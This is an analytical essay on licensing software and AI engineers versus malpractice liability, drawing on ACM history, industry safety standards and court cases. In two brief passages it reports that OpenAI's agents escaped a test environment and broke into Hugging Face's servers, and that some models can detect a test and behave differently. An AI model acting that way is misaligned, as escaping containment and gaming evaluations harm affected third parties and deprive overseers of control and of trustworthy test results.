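Some people who admire the structural engineer's stamp still oppose a compulsory licence. In his September 2026 essay *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, Pete Warden, a software engineer who has worked at Apple, complains that software engineers can release code that kills hundreds of people without facing anything like a structural engineer's accountability. California made civil engineers get licences after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people, and Warden expects the public to lose patience with software too.

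But he thinks that restricting who may practise "just won't work". By his figures, the United States has about two million software engineers, many of them self-taught, and only about 200,000 civil engineers. Software also has no fixed location, and many projects pass through so many hands that nobody clearly owns them.

Warden would start with voluntary accreditation, an ethics code that computer science students must accept before they graduate, and new rules in already heavily regulated fields such as health and transport. Each project would have one owner with the power to veto unsafe decisions. Executives could still dismiss the owner, but a written objection citing a recognised code of ethics would help anyone who later sued the company. This would give software something like an engineer of record without a state board. But no law would require the owner's signature, so the veto would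 depend on the company choosing to respect it.

### Two ways to design a compulsory licence

A law could require a licensed engineer to seal each safety-critical release, which is closest to existing PE practice and to what Laplante wanted. Or it could require everyone who builds commercial AI to hold a license, as Sharma proposes.

| | Seal on safety-critical releases | Licence for all commercial AI work |
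|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | The engineer in responsible charge of software that could kill, injure or badly damage property | Everyone who trains or configures AI products, plus anyone else the board includes |
| What they sign | The specification, the test results and the exact version released | One person approves the finished product; the others follow the standards and keep records |
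| Who examines them | A state board, with a new national exam | A new federal board |
| What happens after a failure | The state board can discipline the engineer who sealed the release, and victims can sue the engineer and the company | The federal board can discipline anyone who broke the standards, and victims can sue for malpractice |

The first design covers software based on how dangerous it is, and the second based on whether it uses AI. The first would require a seal for a car's braking software even if it contained no AI, while Sharma's licence might not cover it. Her licence would cover one of her own examples, a chatbot that gives harmful advice to people with eating disorders. The first design would cover that chatbot only if the legislature decided that such chatbots were safety-critical.

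### An example: dosing software for an insulin pump

Suppose a company makes an insulin pump. Before a meal, the wearer enters the amount of carbohydrate, and the pump works out the dose:

*dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active*

One wearer needs a unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each extra unit lowers blood glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The meal contains 60 grams. The wearer's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 100, and 2 units from an earlier dose are still working. The pump should give 6 units for the meal plus 2 to lower the glucose to its target, minus the 2 still working, for a total of 6.

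If the law required a seal on insulin pump software, a licensed engineer would take charge of the work when the company wrote the specification. The engineer might require the pump to warn the wearer and stop suggesting doses if it loses its record of recent ones. The engineer would then direct the tests, send back anything that failed, and seal the specification, the results and the exact version of the program. The Food and Drug Administration would still review insulin pumps before they go on sale, as it does now.

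Six months later the company releases an update to make the battery last longer. The update also needs a seal, consistent with NSPE's view that upgrades deserve the same standard of care as the first launch. But the new version stores recent doses in memory that is erased when the wearer changes the battery, and it gives no warning. One evening the wearer changes the battery just before dinner. The pump calculates the dose as if no insulin were active and gives 8 units, which is 2 too many. The extra insulin is enough to lower the wearer's glucose by another 100 mg/dL, in theory from the target to zero, and the wearer falls unconscious long before it gets that low.

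The board would ask the engineer for the test records. If nobody had tried changing the battery, the engineer would have trouble explaining why, and could lose the licence even if the wearer recovered. If a colleague had faked the test, the engineer would have a better defence. But under a law like Missouri's at the time of the Hyatt collapse, the seal might still make the engineer responsible. The wearer could sue the company for a defective product and the engineer for negligence, and an insurer would probably pay most of any damages.

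Under Sharma's design, the people who wrote this pump's software might not need a licence, because the formula involves no AI. If the company had replaced the formula with a model trained on thousands of patients' glucose records, the people who trained the model would need licences, and whoever gave final approval would be accountable for the whole pump. The law might still not cover the programmer who put the dose record in the wrong kind of memory, unless the board counted that job as AI engineering.

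The seal seems better suited to a product like this, which has a known purpose and dangers that an engineer can list and test for. Even here, Sharma's licence has the advantage of giving more people a duty to speak up. A junior engineer who noticed the blank memory could face discipline for keeping quiet, whereas an unlicensed programmer under the seal-only design would have no such duty. A general chatbot is a harder case for the seal because users may ask it for almost anything, and no engineer could test every use before release.

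### Would a licence protect engineers from their employers?

Sharma writes that under enforceable standards a licensed engineer would hold "the trump card on development decisions." Warden points out that an executive can now overrule an engineer who objects, and hire a replacement if the engineer quits. Licensing would make that harder, because the replacement would risk the same penalty.

A dispute at OpenAI is a useful test of how far this protection would go. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. By October 1 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

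CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not describe in detail what the researchers had done.

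The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter warned that the company's handling of the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. The public facts do not show which account is right.

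A licence might not have covered the three, who were safety researchers. Neither account describes them as approving OpenAI's products, and Sharma's board would have to decide whether their work counted as AI engineering or as exempt research. Neither design seems likely to have applied to the break-in either, because the agents escaped during a test, when there was no release for an engineer to approve.

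Even with licences, the three would have had no signature to withhold, because nobody seems to have asked them to approve anything. The dispute was about what they told people outside the company. A profession's rules could have helped if they clearly defined what safety information engineers may give to outside evaluators. Korbak could then have cited a public rule to challenge OpenAI's internal policy. But the rules would almost certainly also protect confidential information, and a licensing board would have had to decide which disclosures were allowed.

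They would have needed a court, not the board, to get their jobs back. Courts in Colorado and Illinois have disagreed about whether a profession's rules protect an employee fired for following them.

California's AI safety law already gives some AI workers whistleblower protection without a licence. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That could well include safety researchers, but it leaves out most of the engineers who build the models.

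Those engineers probably have more to gain from a licence. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that an engineer sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in California, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok. If a licensing law had required him to report those concerns, he could argue that xAI fired him for obeying the law.

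Licensing could also give employers more power over engineers. A company that accuses an engineer of leaking secrets can already dismiss and sue them. Under a licensing law, it could complain to the board as well, and an engineer who lost the case there might be unable to work for any other AI company.

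## The case that software lacks the agreed standards a licence needs

A licensing board needs agreed standards to examine applicants and to judge when an engineer's work has fallen short. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, concluded that software did not have such standards.

### ACM's vote against licensing

In 1998 the Texas engineering board started licensing software engineers. It asked two professional bodies, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, for help with its exams. An ACM panel asked the board's representatives why they wanted the licence, and they replied, "To assure the public safety." The panel concluded that no licence could do this yet, because nobody knew how to write a test that would pick out people whose programs would never endanger anyone.

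In May 1999, ACM's council voted against licensing. It explained in *Not Now, Not Like This* (2000) that "we do not have building codes for programs." It also pointed out that the Texas licence covered consultants but not employees of companies that make safety-critical systems. Several council members worried that engineering bodies, which get part of their income from licence fees, wanted control of a growing field.

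The panel disagreed about whether to help Texas anyway. Some members thought licensing was inevitable and that ACM should at least improve it. Others hoped a licence would push the field to mature. The majority feared that ACM's involvement would "lull people into thinking we do know how to assure the public safety". Such false reassurance could cause harm if, for example, a hospital trusted an engineer's seal and did less testing of its own.

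ACM kept working with the IEEE Computer Society on a "body of knowledge", an agreed account of what a software engineer should know. In June 2000 ACM's council withdrew from the joint committee, which it thought had become too focused on PE licensing. Not everyone in ACM agreed. The leaders and members of its software engineering group were divided and took no public position, as the group's chair, David Notkin, reported in *SIGSOFT Annual Report* (2000). ACM's magazine later ran *Licensing Professional Software Engineers*, an article urging professional bodies to lead the discussion about licensing.

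### The task force on safety-critical software

ACM also asked two computer scientists, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, to lead a task force on safety-critical software. Leveson had investigated the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The other members included an expert on certifying aircraft software and a vice president of a company that made medical implants. They unanimously rejected licensing under the PE system, for reasons set out by Knight and Leveson (2002) in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*

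One reason was the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam. At the time, every candidate spent the morning on a general section that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and a student who learned all that would have little time left for software. The afternoon section could be in the candidate's own field, but only if at least 100 accredited departments taught it. The task force knew of no accredited software engineering degree in the country.

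Knight and Leveson doubted that a better exam would help much. Candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, so NCEES had switched to multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and several that were demonstrably wrong. They thought such questions probably could not measure skill in building safety-critical software. The exams also took about three years to update, and the pass mark reflected only "minimal competence". A higher pass mark would have shut out many people when employers were short of programmers.

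Most states did not restrict a licence to one field. A bridge engineer could judge themselves competent to approve a pacemaker's software, and the state licensing board could discipline them only if that judgment turned out to be wrong.

Some of these objections are out of date. ABET accredited its first software engineering degrees soon after the article appeared, and in 2014 NCEES replaced the general paper with a separate FE exam for each field. The electrical and computer exam no longer covers fluid mechanics, though only a few of its 110 questions are about software. NCEES also ran a PE exam in software engineering from 2013 to 2019, so it is possible to write one, but it is unclear whether the people who passed it wrote safer software.

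Warden suggests that ACM itself could accredit senior engineers. Knight and Leveson expected any voluntary certificate to face the same legal pressure as a licence to use objective questions, and noted that employers and programmers had largely ignored earlier certificates.

### What a licence would have to show

The case against licensing comes down to three requirements that software supposedly cannot meet:

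1. Examiners can write down and test what a competent engineer knows.
2. Engineers who know it build safer software than those who don't.
3. A board can tell when an engineer's work has fallen short.

Supporters accepted that a licence requires testable knowledge. *The Emerging Consensus on the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2000), a paper about the joint project, acknowledged that nobody could validate a licensing exam without a consensus on what the field contains. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that the project had deliberately left out the specialist knowledge needed for safety-critical software, such as how to build programs that must respond within a fixed time. An exam based on the project's work would therefore have omitted the knowledge most relevant to protecting the public.

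Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software testing expert on the task force, doubted that there was a consensus. He wrote in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* (2003) that about 500 people had helped develop the document and that just over 300 of the 340 who voted had approved it. Some of those involved sold exam-preparation courses or profited from contracts that required heavy paperwork. Kaner thought the chapters on testing favoured slow, bureaucratic methods that programmers had already rejected. If the document became the basis for a licence, engineers who used better methods could have trouble defending them in court.

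ACM had reviewed the document, judged it seriously flawed and withdrawn. This was a more serious sign of disagreement than the small number of votes, three hundred for a whole profession, because small committees also write building codes.

### Checking a beam and testing a program

Structural engineers can show that a design is safe in a way that programmers usually can't. Suppose a steel beam spans 20 feet and carries 1,000 pounds per foot, including its own weight. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest in the middle:

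*moment = load per foot × span² ÷ 8 = 1,000 × 20² ÷ 8 = 50,000 pound-feet*

That bending moment equals 600,000 pound-inches. Dividing it by the section modulus, a measure of how well the beam's shape resists bending, gives the stress in the steel. If the modulus is 30 cubic inches, the stress is 20,000 pounds per square inch. If the building code allows 30,000, the beam passes.

A second engineer can repeat this calculation in a few minutes and should get the same answer. The result also covers loads that nobody calculated, because stress rises in proportion to load, so a beam that can carry 1,000 pounds per foot can also carry 900.

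A small difference in how someone uses a program can make it fail dangerously. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat patients correctly for months and then give an overdose because the operator had corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds. A tester who made the same correction slowly would not have found the fault.

Testing every possibility is rarely practical. A program with 30 on/off settings has about a billion combinations, which a computer running 1,000 tests a second could get through in 12 days. With 60 settings, the same computer would need about 37 million years.

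Testers therefore try a sample and estimate how often the program fails. If it passes all *n* independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, one computer would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

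But structural engineering is not always as simple as one beam, as the errors in the Florida bridge design show. IEEE-USA InSight's *Get Software Right*, an article in favour of licensing, concedes that bridges and buildings still fall. ACM's panel wanted a test that would guarantee safe work, and no civil engineering exam does that either. A fairer question would be whether people who follow accepted software methods make fewer dangerous mistakes. Knight and Leveson's best point was that researchers had done little to find out.

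### Fifty years of federal software standards

NIST has spent decades trying to write software standards. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes how the agency started with simple matters such as punch cards and magnetic tape, then moved on to how programmers should work.

A 1976 standard set out how to document each stage of a project. When NIST held a workshop on it six years later, the common view was that following it had not produced useful results. In 1983 NIST recommended that programmers write a detailed testing plan before any code. Projects that planned everything first tended to run late and over budget, while commercial companies ignored the standards and sold better software for less. NIST admitted that no single technique "can guarantee correct, error-free software".

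NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of these standards. Most of those that remain concern encryption, where an algorithm does one narrow job and a laboratory can check whether a company has implemented it correctly.

NIST now mostly publishes voluntary frameworks. Its Cybersecurity Framework refers companies to controls that call for monitoring "organization-defined metrics" at "organization-defined frequencies". A licensing board could hardly punish an engineer for missing a target the engineer's own employer chose. Yet since 2018 an Ohio law has protected businesses from liability for data breaches if they reasonably conform to a recognised framework such as this one. Choi thinks this protection makes little sense, because a company can adopt the framework without changing anything it does.

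More detailed guidance may be coming. Under a 2025 executive order, NIST formed a consortium with companies to show how to apply its framework for secure software development. The first draft was only a high-level overview, according to Information Security Buzz (2025).

Choi concludes that there may be no single reasonable standard of care for all software. In the earlier *Institutional Choice for Software Safety Standards* (2022), Choi argued that gathering more experts in a central agency would not supply knowledge the experts lack, and that it would be better to study what programmers actually do.

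The history is good evidence against a universal standard, but weaker evidence against standards for one kind of product. Progress on these narrower standards has also been slow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a policy on medical device software in 1987, never finished it, and withdrew it in 2005.

A licensing board may not need a complete standard. It can discipline an engineer who skipped an obvious check, as in the Hyatt case and the insulin pump example. It would have more trouble with an engineer who tested carefully but chose methods that other competent engineers would have rejected. A court would have the same trouble in a malpractice suit.

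### Standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices

Supporters of licensing can answer that much has changed since 2000. In 2024 the IEEE Computer Society published the fourth version of its *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*, which covers 18 areas, including new ones on architecture, security and operations. The guide is still closer to a syllabus than a building code. It can help an examiner choose topics, but it does not specify how much testing a pacemaker needs or make anyone accountable for a product.

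The industry standards are stricter. DO-178C covers aircraft software, ISO 26262 covers the electronics and software in road vehicles, and IEC 62304 covers medical device software.

| Standard | How it grades danger | What it requires for the most dangerous software | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Levels A to E, by how badly a failure would affect the aircraft | 71 objectives, 30 of them with independent checks, and a traceable link from each requirement to the code and tests | The company seeking approval |
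| ISO 26262 | Levels A to D, by how serious the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could keep control | A hazard analysis, strongly recommended design and test methods, and an independent safety assessment | The company, which must appoint a safety manager; a named person signs the release |
| IEC 62304 | Classes A to C, by how seriously the software could injure someone | A detailed design, tests of each part, control of known risks, and a process for fixing problems | The manufacturer; test records identify the tester |

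None of the three standards requires a PE licence. The signature under ISO 26262 most resembles a PE's seal, but no state board oversees it, and US law does not require carmakers to follow the standard. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets its rules. It also authorises individual engineers to approve technical data on its behalf, and they sign for what they approve. The FDA recognises IEC 62304, and manufacturers can cite it when they apply to sell a device.

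These standards contain plenty that an examiner could test. Suppose an alarm must sound if an aircraft is low and either its landing gear or its flaps are up. For software whose failure would be most dangerous, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition can change the result on its own. Here, four well-chosen combinations of the three conditions are enough, out of eight possible. An examiner could ask candidates to choose such a set and mark the answer right or wrong. A board could also check an engineer's records to see whether anyone ran the tests.

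It is harder to show that the standards make software safe. They help developers catch programs that depart from their requirements more than they help them catch dangerous requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software largely did what Boeing had specified, but the specification allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. This contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

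Experts also still disagree about how to build safety-critical software. Some think it needs detailed plans before anyone writes code, while others think short cycles of building and revising are safer. Choi notes that vendors successfully pushed for a looser version of the aircraft standard. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Leveson (2020) still argued that using software to control dangerous systems requires new engineering approaches.

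ACM's remark about building codes is therefore no longer quite true of aircraft, cars and medical devices, though it still seems mostly right about software in general. An exam could focus on one of these industries, but under the usual state rules the licence would not limit the engineer to working in that industry.

### Could anyone set a fair exam on AI?

NIST's 2023 framework for AI lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, fairness and explainability, but leaves its users to choose how to measure them and what score is good enough.

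Choi nevertheless thinks AI could be easier to standardise than ordinary software. AI's core methods are mathematical, like those of encryption, and NIST could certify sets of test data. Only a handful of companies lead the field, and the number of qualified practitioners is still fairly small. Choi's rough guide to that number is the attendance at top AI conferences, about 63,000.

That count misses many of the people who adapt models that others have trained, and Sharma's licence would probably cover some of them. The comparison with encryption is also too hopeful, because the mathematics of training, though exact, does not let a developer predict what a chatbot will say to someone with an eating disorder.

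Developers can specify an AI model's training data, the goal of its training and written rules for how it should behave, but not how it will choose each answer. Training produces that procedure as billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. A standard like DO-178C is hard to apply here because there are no lines of code to link to each requirement.

A narrow product is easier to control. If an insulin pump used a trained model, the manufacturer could add ordinary code that blocks any dose above a fixed limit, and test that code in the usual way. The limit would prevent the largest overdoses, though smaller doses could still be wrong.

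Testing a general chatbot is much harder. Suppose a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answers. By the same rule as before, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, that could mean 1,000 dangerous answers. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but people ask for things no tester thought of, and some models can detect a test and behave differently.

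Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power. They are worse at predicting which new abilities or unwanted behaviours will come with the improvement. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI presumably did not expect.

An examiner could still ask fair questions about known mistakes. For example, a developer building a model to find disease in chest scans might put some of a patient's scans in the training data and others in the test data. The exam could ask why the test score would be misleading. The clear answer is that the model may be recognising the patient instead of the disease, and an engineer who cannot explain this probably shouldn't approve a diagnostic tool. An exam like this might have kept some developers from selling the faulty Covid-19 tools that Sharma discusses.

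A fair exam could not include a question on whether a particular general chatbot is safe enough to release, because experts disagree on the answer and the wrong options in a multiple-choice question must be demonstrably wrong. Yet the engineer who gives final approval would have to decide this.

The exam would also go out of date quickly. On the three-year cycle that Knight and Leveson described, candidates in late 2026 could be taking an exam written in 2023, when developers worried much more about what chatbots said than about agents running commands on other people's computers. An exam could probably set a useful minimum for people who build narrow products such as the chest-scan model. For general models, it could screen out people who make known mistakes, but passing would be weak evidence that the engineer's next model was safe.

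## The case for malpractice liability without a licence

A court can judge people by the standards of a profession even if no state licenses them. Judges could therefore treat software developers as professionals and let people sue them for malpractice, without a licensing exam or board. Choi thinks judges should do this, but so far they have nearly always refused. In *Computer Malpractice* (1996, updated 2000), Kaner counted between one and five successful computer malpractice suits in the country, depending on which cases qualify.

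### A dispute over a hospital's billing system

The leading case began when Staten Island Hospital in New York needed new billing and accounting software. Its consultant ranked Hospital Computer Systems the least suitable of three suppliers. Talks with one of the others failed, and in 1985 the hospital hired Hospital Computer Systems anyway, for more than $20,000 a month. The system went live in January 1986 with many faults, and a second consultant concluded that nobody could fully fix them. The hospital kept paying while it quietly bought a replacement. In February 1989 it disconnected the data line without notice and stopped paying.

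In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the company sued the hospital for breach of contract, and the hospital counterclaimed for breach of warranty and several torts, including professional malpractice. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed all the tort claims but allowed part of the warranty claims to proceed.

The judge wrote that "a profession is not a business" and listed the traits that distinguish one:

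- extensive formal training
- a licence to practise
- a code of ethics much stricter than the marketplace requires
- a system for disciplining members who break the code
- a duty to put social responsibility ahead of money
- an obligation to behave honourably even outside work

The wording came from a 1974 New York case about lawyers' fees. In the judge's view, these traits give clients a reason to trust a professional more than an ordinary business. Software developers lacked them, so they owed only the duties in their contracts and those that arise "under ordinary tort principles". That last phrase leaves room for an ordinary negligence claim. A federal court in Connecticut cited it for that purpose in 2019, in *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers*, a dispute over a broker's trading software.

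The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio rejected another malpractice claim in *Heidtman Steel Products v. Compuware*, a dispute over a computer system. Applying Michigan law, it found that no Michigan court had treated computer consultants as professionals. Michigan courts had also refused malpractice claims against morticians, newspaper publishers and nurses, though they accepted that such work took great skill. Nurses need a licence, so a licence did not guarantee professional status in Michigan. Heidtman could still rely on its contract, and in 2001 the court was trying the case as one of rescission, or cancellation of the contract.

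Choi wrote in 2021 that every court to consider the question had refused to recognise developers as professionals. That is a slight overstatement. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, lists three exceptions:

- In 1986 an Indiana appeals court held a software company liable for taking on work it knew it lacked the skill to do. The court thought that ordering custom software was more like consulting a lawyer than buying seed corn.
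- In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney for bad advice on choosing a computer system. It took the standard of care from the firm's own practice guidelines.
- In 2002 a Delaware court allowed a similar claim under Tennessee law.

Most courts did not follow these rulings. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), a federal court in Minnesota wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of courts had rejected such claims. It distinguished the Ernst & Whinney case as one about accountants, who were already professionals.

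Tobey expects that explanation to become less convincing as AI takes over the work of accountants and doctors. If a program makes a diagnosis and no doctor checks it, the programmer may be the nearest person a patient can blame. There is some precedent. Kaner notes that in 1985 the Internal Revenue Service decided that someone who wrote a tax program could count as a tax return preparer, and face the same penalties, if the program did more than mechanical work. But Tobey also relied on signs that software was becoming a profession, including the then-new PE exam, which NCEES has since dropped.

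### Contracts and purely financial losses

Most of these cases were disputes between businesses about money, and malpractice status would help claimants most in such disputes. Software contracts usually limit what the customer can recover. In 1991 a medical clinic sued Wang Laboratories after a Wang employee, trying to repair the clinic's computer, ruined its last backup disk. The clinic lost five years of medical and accounting records. The contract capped Wang's liability. Louisiana law would have lifted the cap for gross negligence, but the court held that the clinic had not proved gross negligence.

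The other barrier is the economic loss rule, which limits the customer to claims under the contract, where the supplier has capped its liability. In 2002 a New York appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Rosenblatt & Co. v. Davidge Data Systems Corp.* It dismissed a negligence claim because the customer showed no duty separate from the contracts, and a malpractice claim because New York does not recognise one against computer consultants. In *Failed Software Implementation*, the Michigan Manufacturers Association tells its members that they cannot sue for malpractice either, but that a contract will not protect a supplier that blatantly misrepresents its product.

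Malpractice claims traditionally escape both the economic loss rule and contractual limits on liability. The economic loss rule did not block Philippe Moransais's claim in Florida because the people who inspected his house were engineers. Kaner writes that courts refuse to enforce caps on malpractice damages as a matter of public policy, and that a California lawyer can face discipline just for putting one in a client's contract. Choi also treats malpractice liability as something no contract can waive. That is too broad for engineers, since Florida and most other states let them limit their personal liability by contract. A court that classed developers with engineers might therefore still enforce a cap.

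People physically injured by software have less need of malpractice law. According to an article on Lawfare, AI developers already owe reasonable care to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk of injury or property damage. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no contract with the developer, and the harm isn't only financial. Professional status would therefore most help customers that lose only money, such as companies whose billing systems fail. In a case about injury or death, it would mainly change the standard of care, which could help the developer.

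### Choi's three conditions

Choi thinks judges are wrong to rely on the list of traits. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (2021) traces the list to early twentieth-century sociologists trying to explain what made medicine, law and the clergy "gentlemanly". Later critics accused them of simply describing occupations that already had high status. The list also doesn't fit the history well, because courts developed malpractice law when doctors and lawyers had little prestige and fought among themselves.

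Choi (2019), in *Software As a Profession*, proposed a different test, based on the hazards of the work. Courts should defer to an occupation's customs when three things are true:

1. Bad outcomes are inevitable, even for competent practitioners.
2. They happen because the science is uncertain, so experts can reasonably disagree about what to do.
3. Society badly needs the work anyway.

Doctors meet all three conditions, but barbers do not, because they seldom hurt anyone. Electricians sometimes cause fires, but they largely agree on how to wire a house, so a jury can tell who was careless. Keeping tigers is dangerous and uncertain, but society could manage without it.

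Software clearly meets the condition about bad outcomes. Any large program contains faults that its developers have not found.

There is also good evidence of scientific uncertainty about software in general. Programs that passed the Orange Book, an American government standard for computer security, resisted attacks no better than others. Many teams measure their testing by the share of the code their tests run, but researchers have found that this share does not reliably indicate how well the tests find faults. A developer can therefore follow a respected method carefully and still have little proof that it worked.

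The evidence for Choi's argument is weaker for safety-critical software, which is the software people most want to regulate. Developers of aircraft software already share a detailed standard, and a jury could ask whether they ran the tests it requires. In that respect they are more like electricians than doctors, although experts still disagree about how to plan such software.

Whether society needs the work depends on the program. A hospital could hardly function without its records system, but few people would suffer if a phone game disappeared. Choi would let courts decide case by case who belongs to the profession, as they have for dentists and nurse practitioners. This approach is flexible, but a developer might not learn which standard applied until after being sued.

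On this theory, a licence is neither necessary nor enough. Choi notes that courts have begun to judge even architects and engineers by ordinary reasonable care, overriding those professions' own experts. He also cites the legal scholar Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that courts were gradually ceasing to defer to custom in malpractice cases. Sharma expects licensed AI engineers to benefit from the customary-care standard, but a licensing law might have to provide for it explicitly.

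### How customary care can protect a developer

Suppose a county's ambulance dispatch program has 20 on/off settings. Testing every combination would take more than a million runs, so the developer tests only the on/off combinations of each pair of settings. This can take as few as eight well-chosen runs, because each run tests one combination for each of the 190 pairs. One night, three settings that were never all on in the same test are on together. The program loses an emergency call, and the caller dies.

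The family's expert testifies that covering every combination of three settings would have required about 20 test runs and would have taken an extra afternoon. The developer's expert replies that many competent teams test only pairs of settings.

Under ordinary negligence, the jury can hear both sides and decide that stopping at pairs was careless, however common it is, because an afternoon of extra testing is a small burden compared with the loss of a life. Under customary care, the jury may decide only whether competent developers accept testing by pairs, and if they do, the developer wins. The developer could win even if most others would have tested combinations of three, because malpractice law can accept the methods of a respectable minority.

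Customary care can also be the stricter rule. If accepted practice for dispatch software required a second team to check the code, a developer who skipped that check could lose even if the jurors thought it excessive. A developer who ran no tests would almost certainly lose under either rule.

Choi defends the protection by arguing that any fault looks obvious once found, so jurors will tend to mistake bad luck for carelessness. This is a reasonable concern, but the family in the example gets nothing from the developer for a fault that a cheap test would have caught. Developers would also have less reason to improve on weak customary practices.

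Kaner nevertheless warned programmers that malpractice suits are the more serious kind. Defendants lose the liability caps in their contracts, and they may also face claims filed after the usual deadline and a higher chance of punitive damages. Kaner is mostly describing what happens after a jury decides whether the developer was careless, whereas Choi is concerned with how it decides. But claimants would face an extra hurdle, since courts in many states won't hear a malpractice claim until a member of the profession certifies that it has merit.

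### Why Choi treats AI differently

AI developers have many customs, most of them learned by trial and error. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi questions whether they will continue to need the special protection that malpractice law gives to customs. He thinks their practices may become uniform enough for ordinary negligence law to work, and that society did not yet depend on what they made when he wrote.

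AI developers choose a type of network, some training data and a few settings, such as how quickly the model learns, and leave the rest to training. In theory their options are vast. PyTorch, a popular toolkit, has 30 built-in versions of the formula that sets how strongly each unit in a network responds, but most developers choose from a short list. Those who adapt an existing model keep most of its design.

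Choi also thinks AI is easier to test. Developers set aside part of their data, often a fifth to a half, and measure how many mistakes the model makes on it. A trained network is a smooth mathematical function, so testing a sample of cases gives some information about the cases in between, as it does for a beam but not for ordinary software. Choi seems to overstate how easy this makes testing, since he acknowledges that models often do worse in real use than in tests, and that small malicious changes to an input can make them behave strangely.

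Choi has no doubt that AI will cause harm even when its developers are competent. But in early 2024 he saw most AI services as dispensable improvements to existing ones. Some leading AI researchers were also asking for slower development, and he questioned whether an occupation should govern itself when its leaders doubted that it could.

For the time being, Choi preferred strict liability, under which whoever creates the risk pays for the harm, however careful they were. The precedent is early aviation, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose legal summaries courts often follow, classed as "ultrahazardous" in 1938. Pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious damage, and air travel was not yet common or essential. Strict liability faded as flying became safer and more common. Choi expected AI to follow a similar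 path, with courts applying a customary care standard to decisions that still depend on judgement and ordinary negligence where experts agree. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, agreed that strict liability was the best rule for the near term.

Far more people rely on AI now than in early 2024, so the claim that it is inessential has weakened the most. The test also has the odd effect of strengthening engineers' case for a more lenient rule as their company makes the public more dependent on its models.

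### Suing an AI developer for negligence

Choi took a somewhat different position later in 2024, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. He wrote that customary care is "arguably" the better fit for AI because practices change too fast for courts to settle on one reasonable way of working. He still thought strict liability made sense for people who believe AI is not ready for release, but he wanted fault to be the starting point. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier position, unless customary care is developing sooner than he first expected.

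If a hospital's AI tool missed a tumour on a scan, the patient would first have to show that the developer was careless. Under the usual standard, the court would compare the developer with a reasonably prudent AI modeller. An unpaid hobbyist would have to know the same common techniques as a paid expert, but neither would have to know the latest research. Someone who only cleaned the training data would face a lower standard.

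The patient would also have to prove that the carelessness caused the injury. The developer might argue that more testing would not have revealed the problem, or that nobody could have foreseen how the hospital would use the tool. Choi thinks this defence is most persuasive when somebody else has substantially changed the model's behaviour by retraining it. He gives little weight to the excuse that the model was unpredictable, because releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls may be the careless act.

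If courts treated AI developers as ordinary employees, their employers would share the liability and would probably insure against it. Companies might then try to avoid that liability by hiring contractors for risky jobs. If courts treated AI developers as professionals, each developer would probably need malpractice insurance, which insurers did not yet sell to them. Choi does not think professional status requires a licence, but he accepts that a licence would help keep out people who release shoddy or malicious models.

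The main danger of customary care for AI is that a few companies could set the customs that excuse them. Even under ordinary negligence, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, a developer that carries out all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable when someone gets around its safeguards, including when its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. Choi replies that developers would still be liable under customary care for obviously unacceptable conduct, which a jury can recognise without an expert. He wants somebody to compile a list of the worst AI practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

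### Courts first, or a profession first

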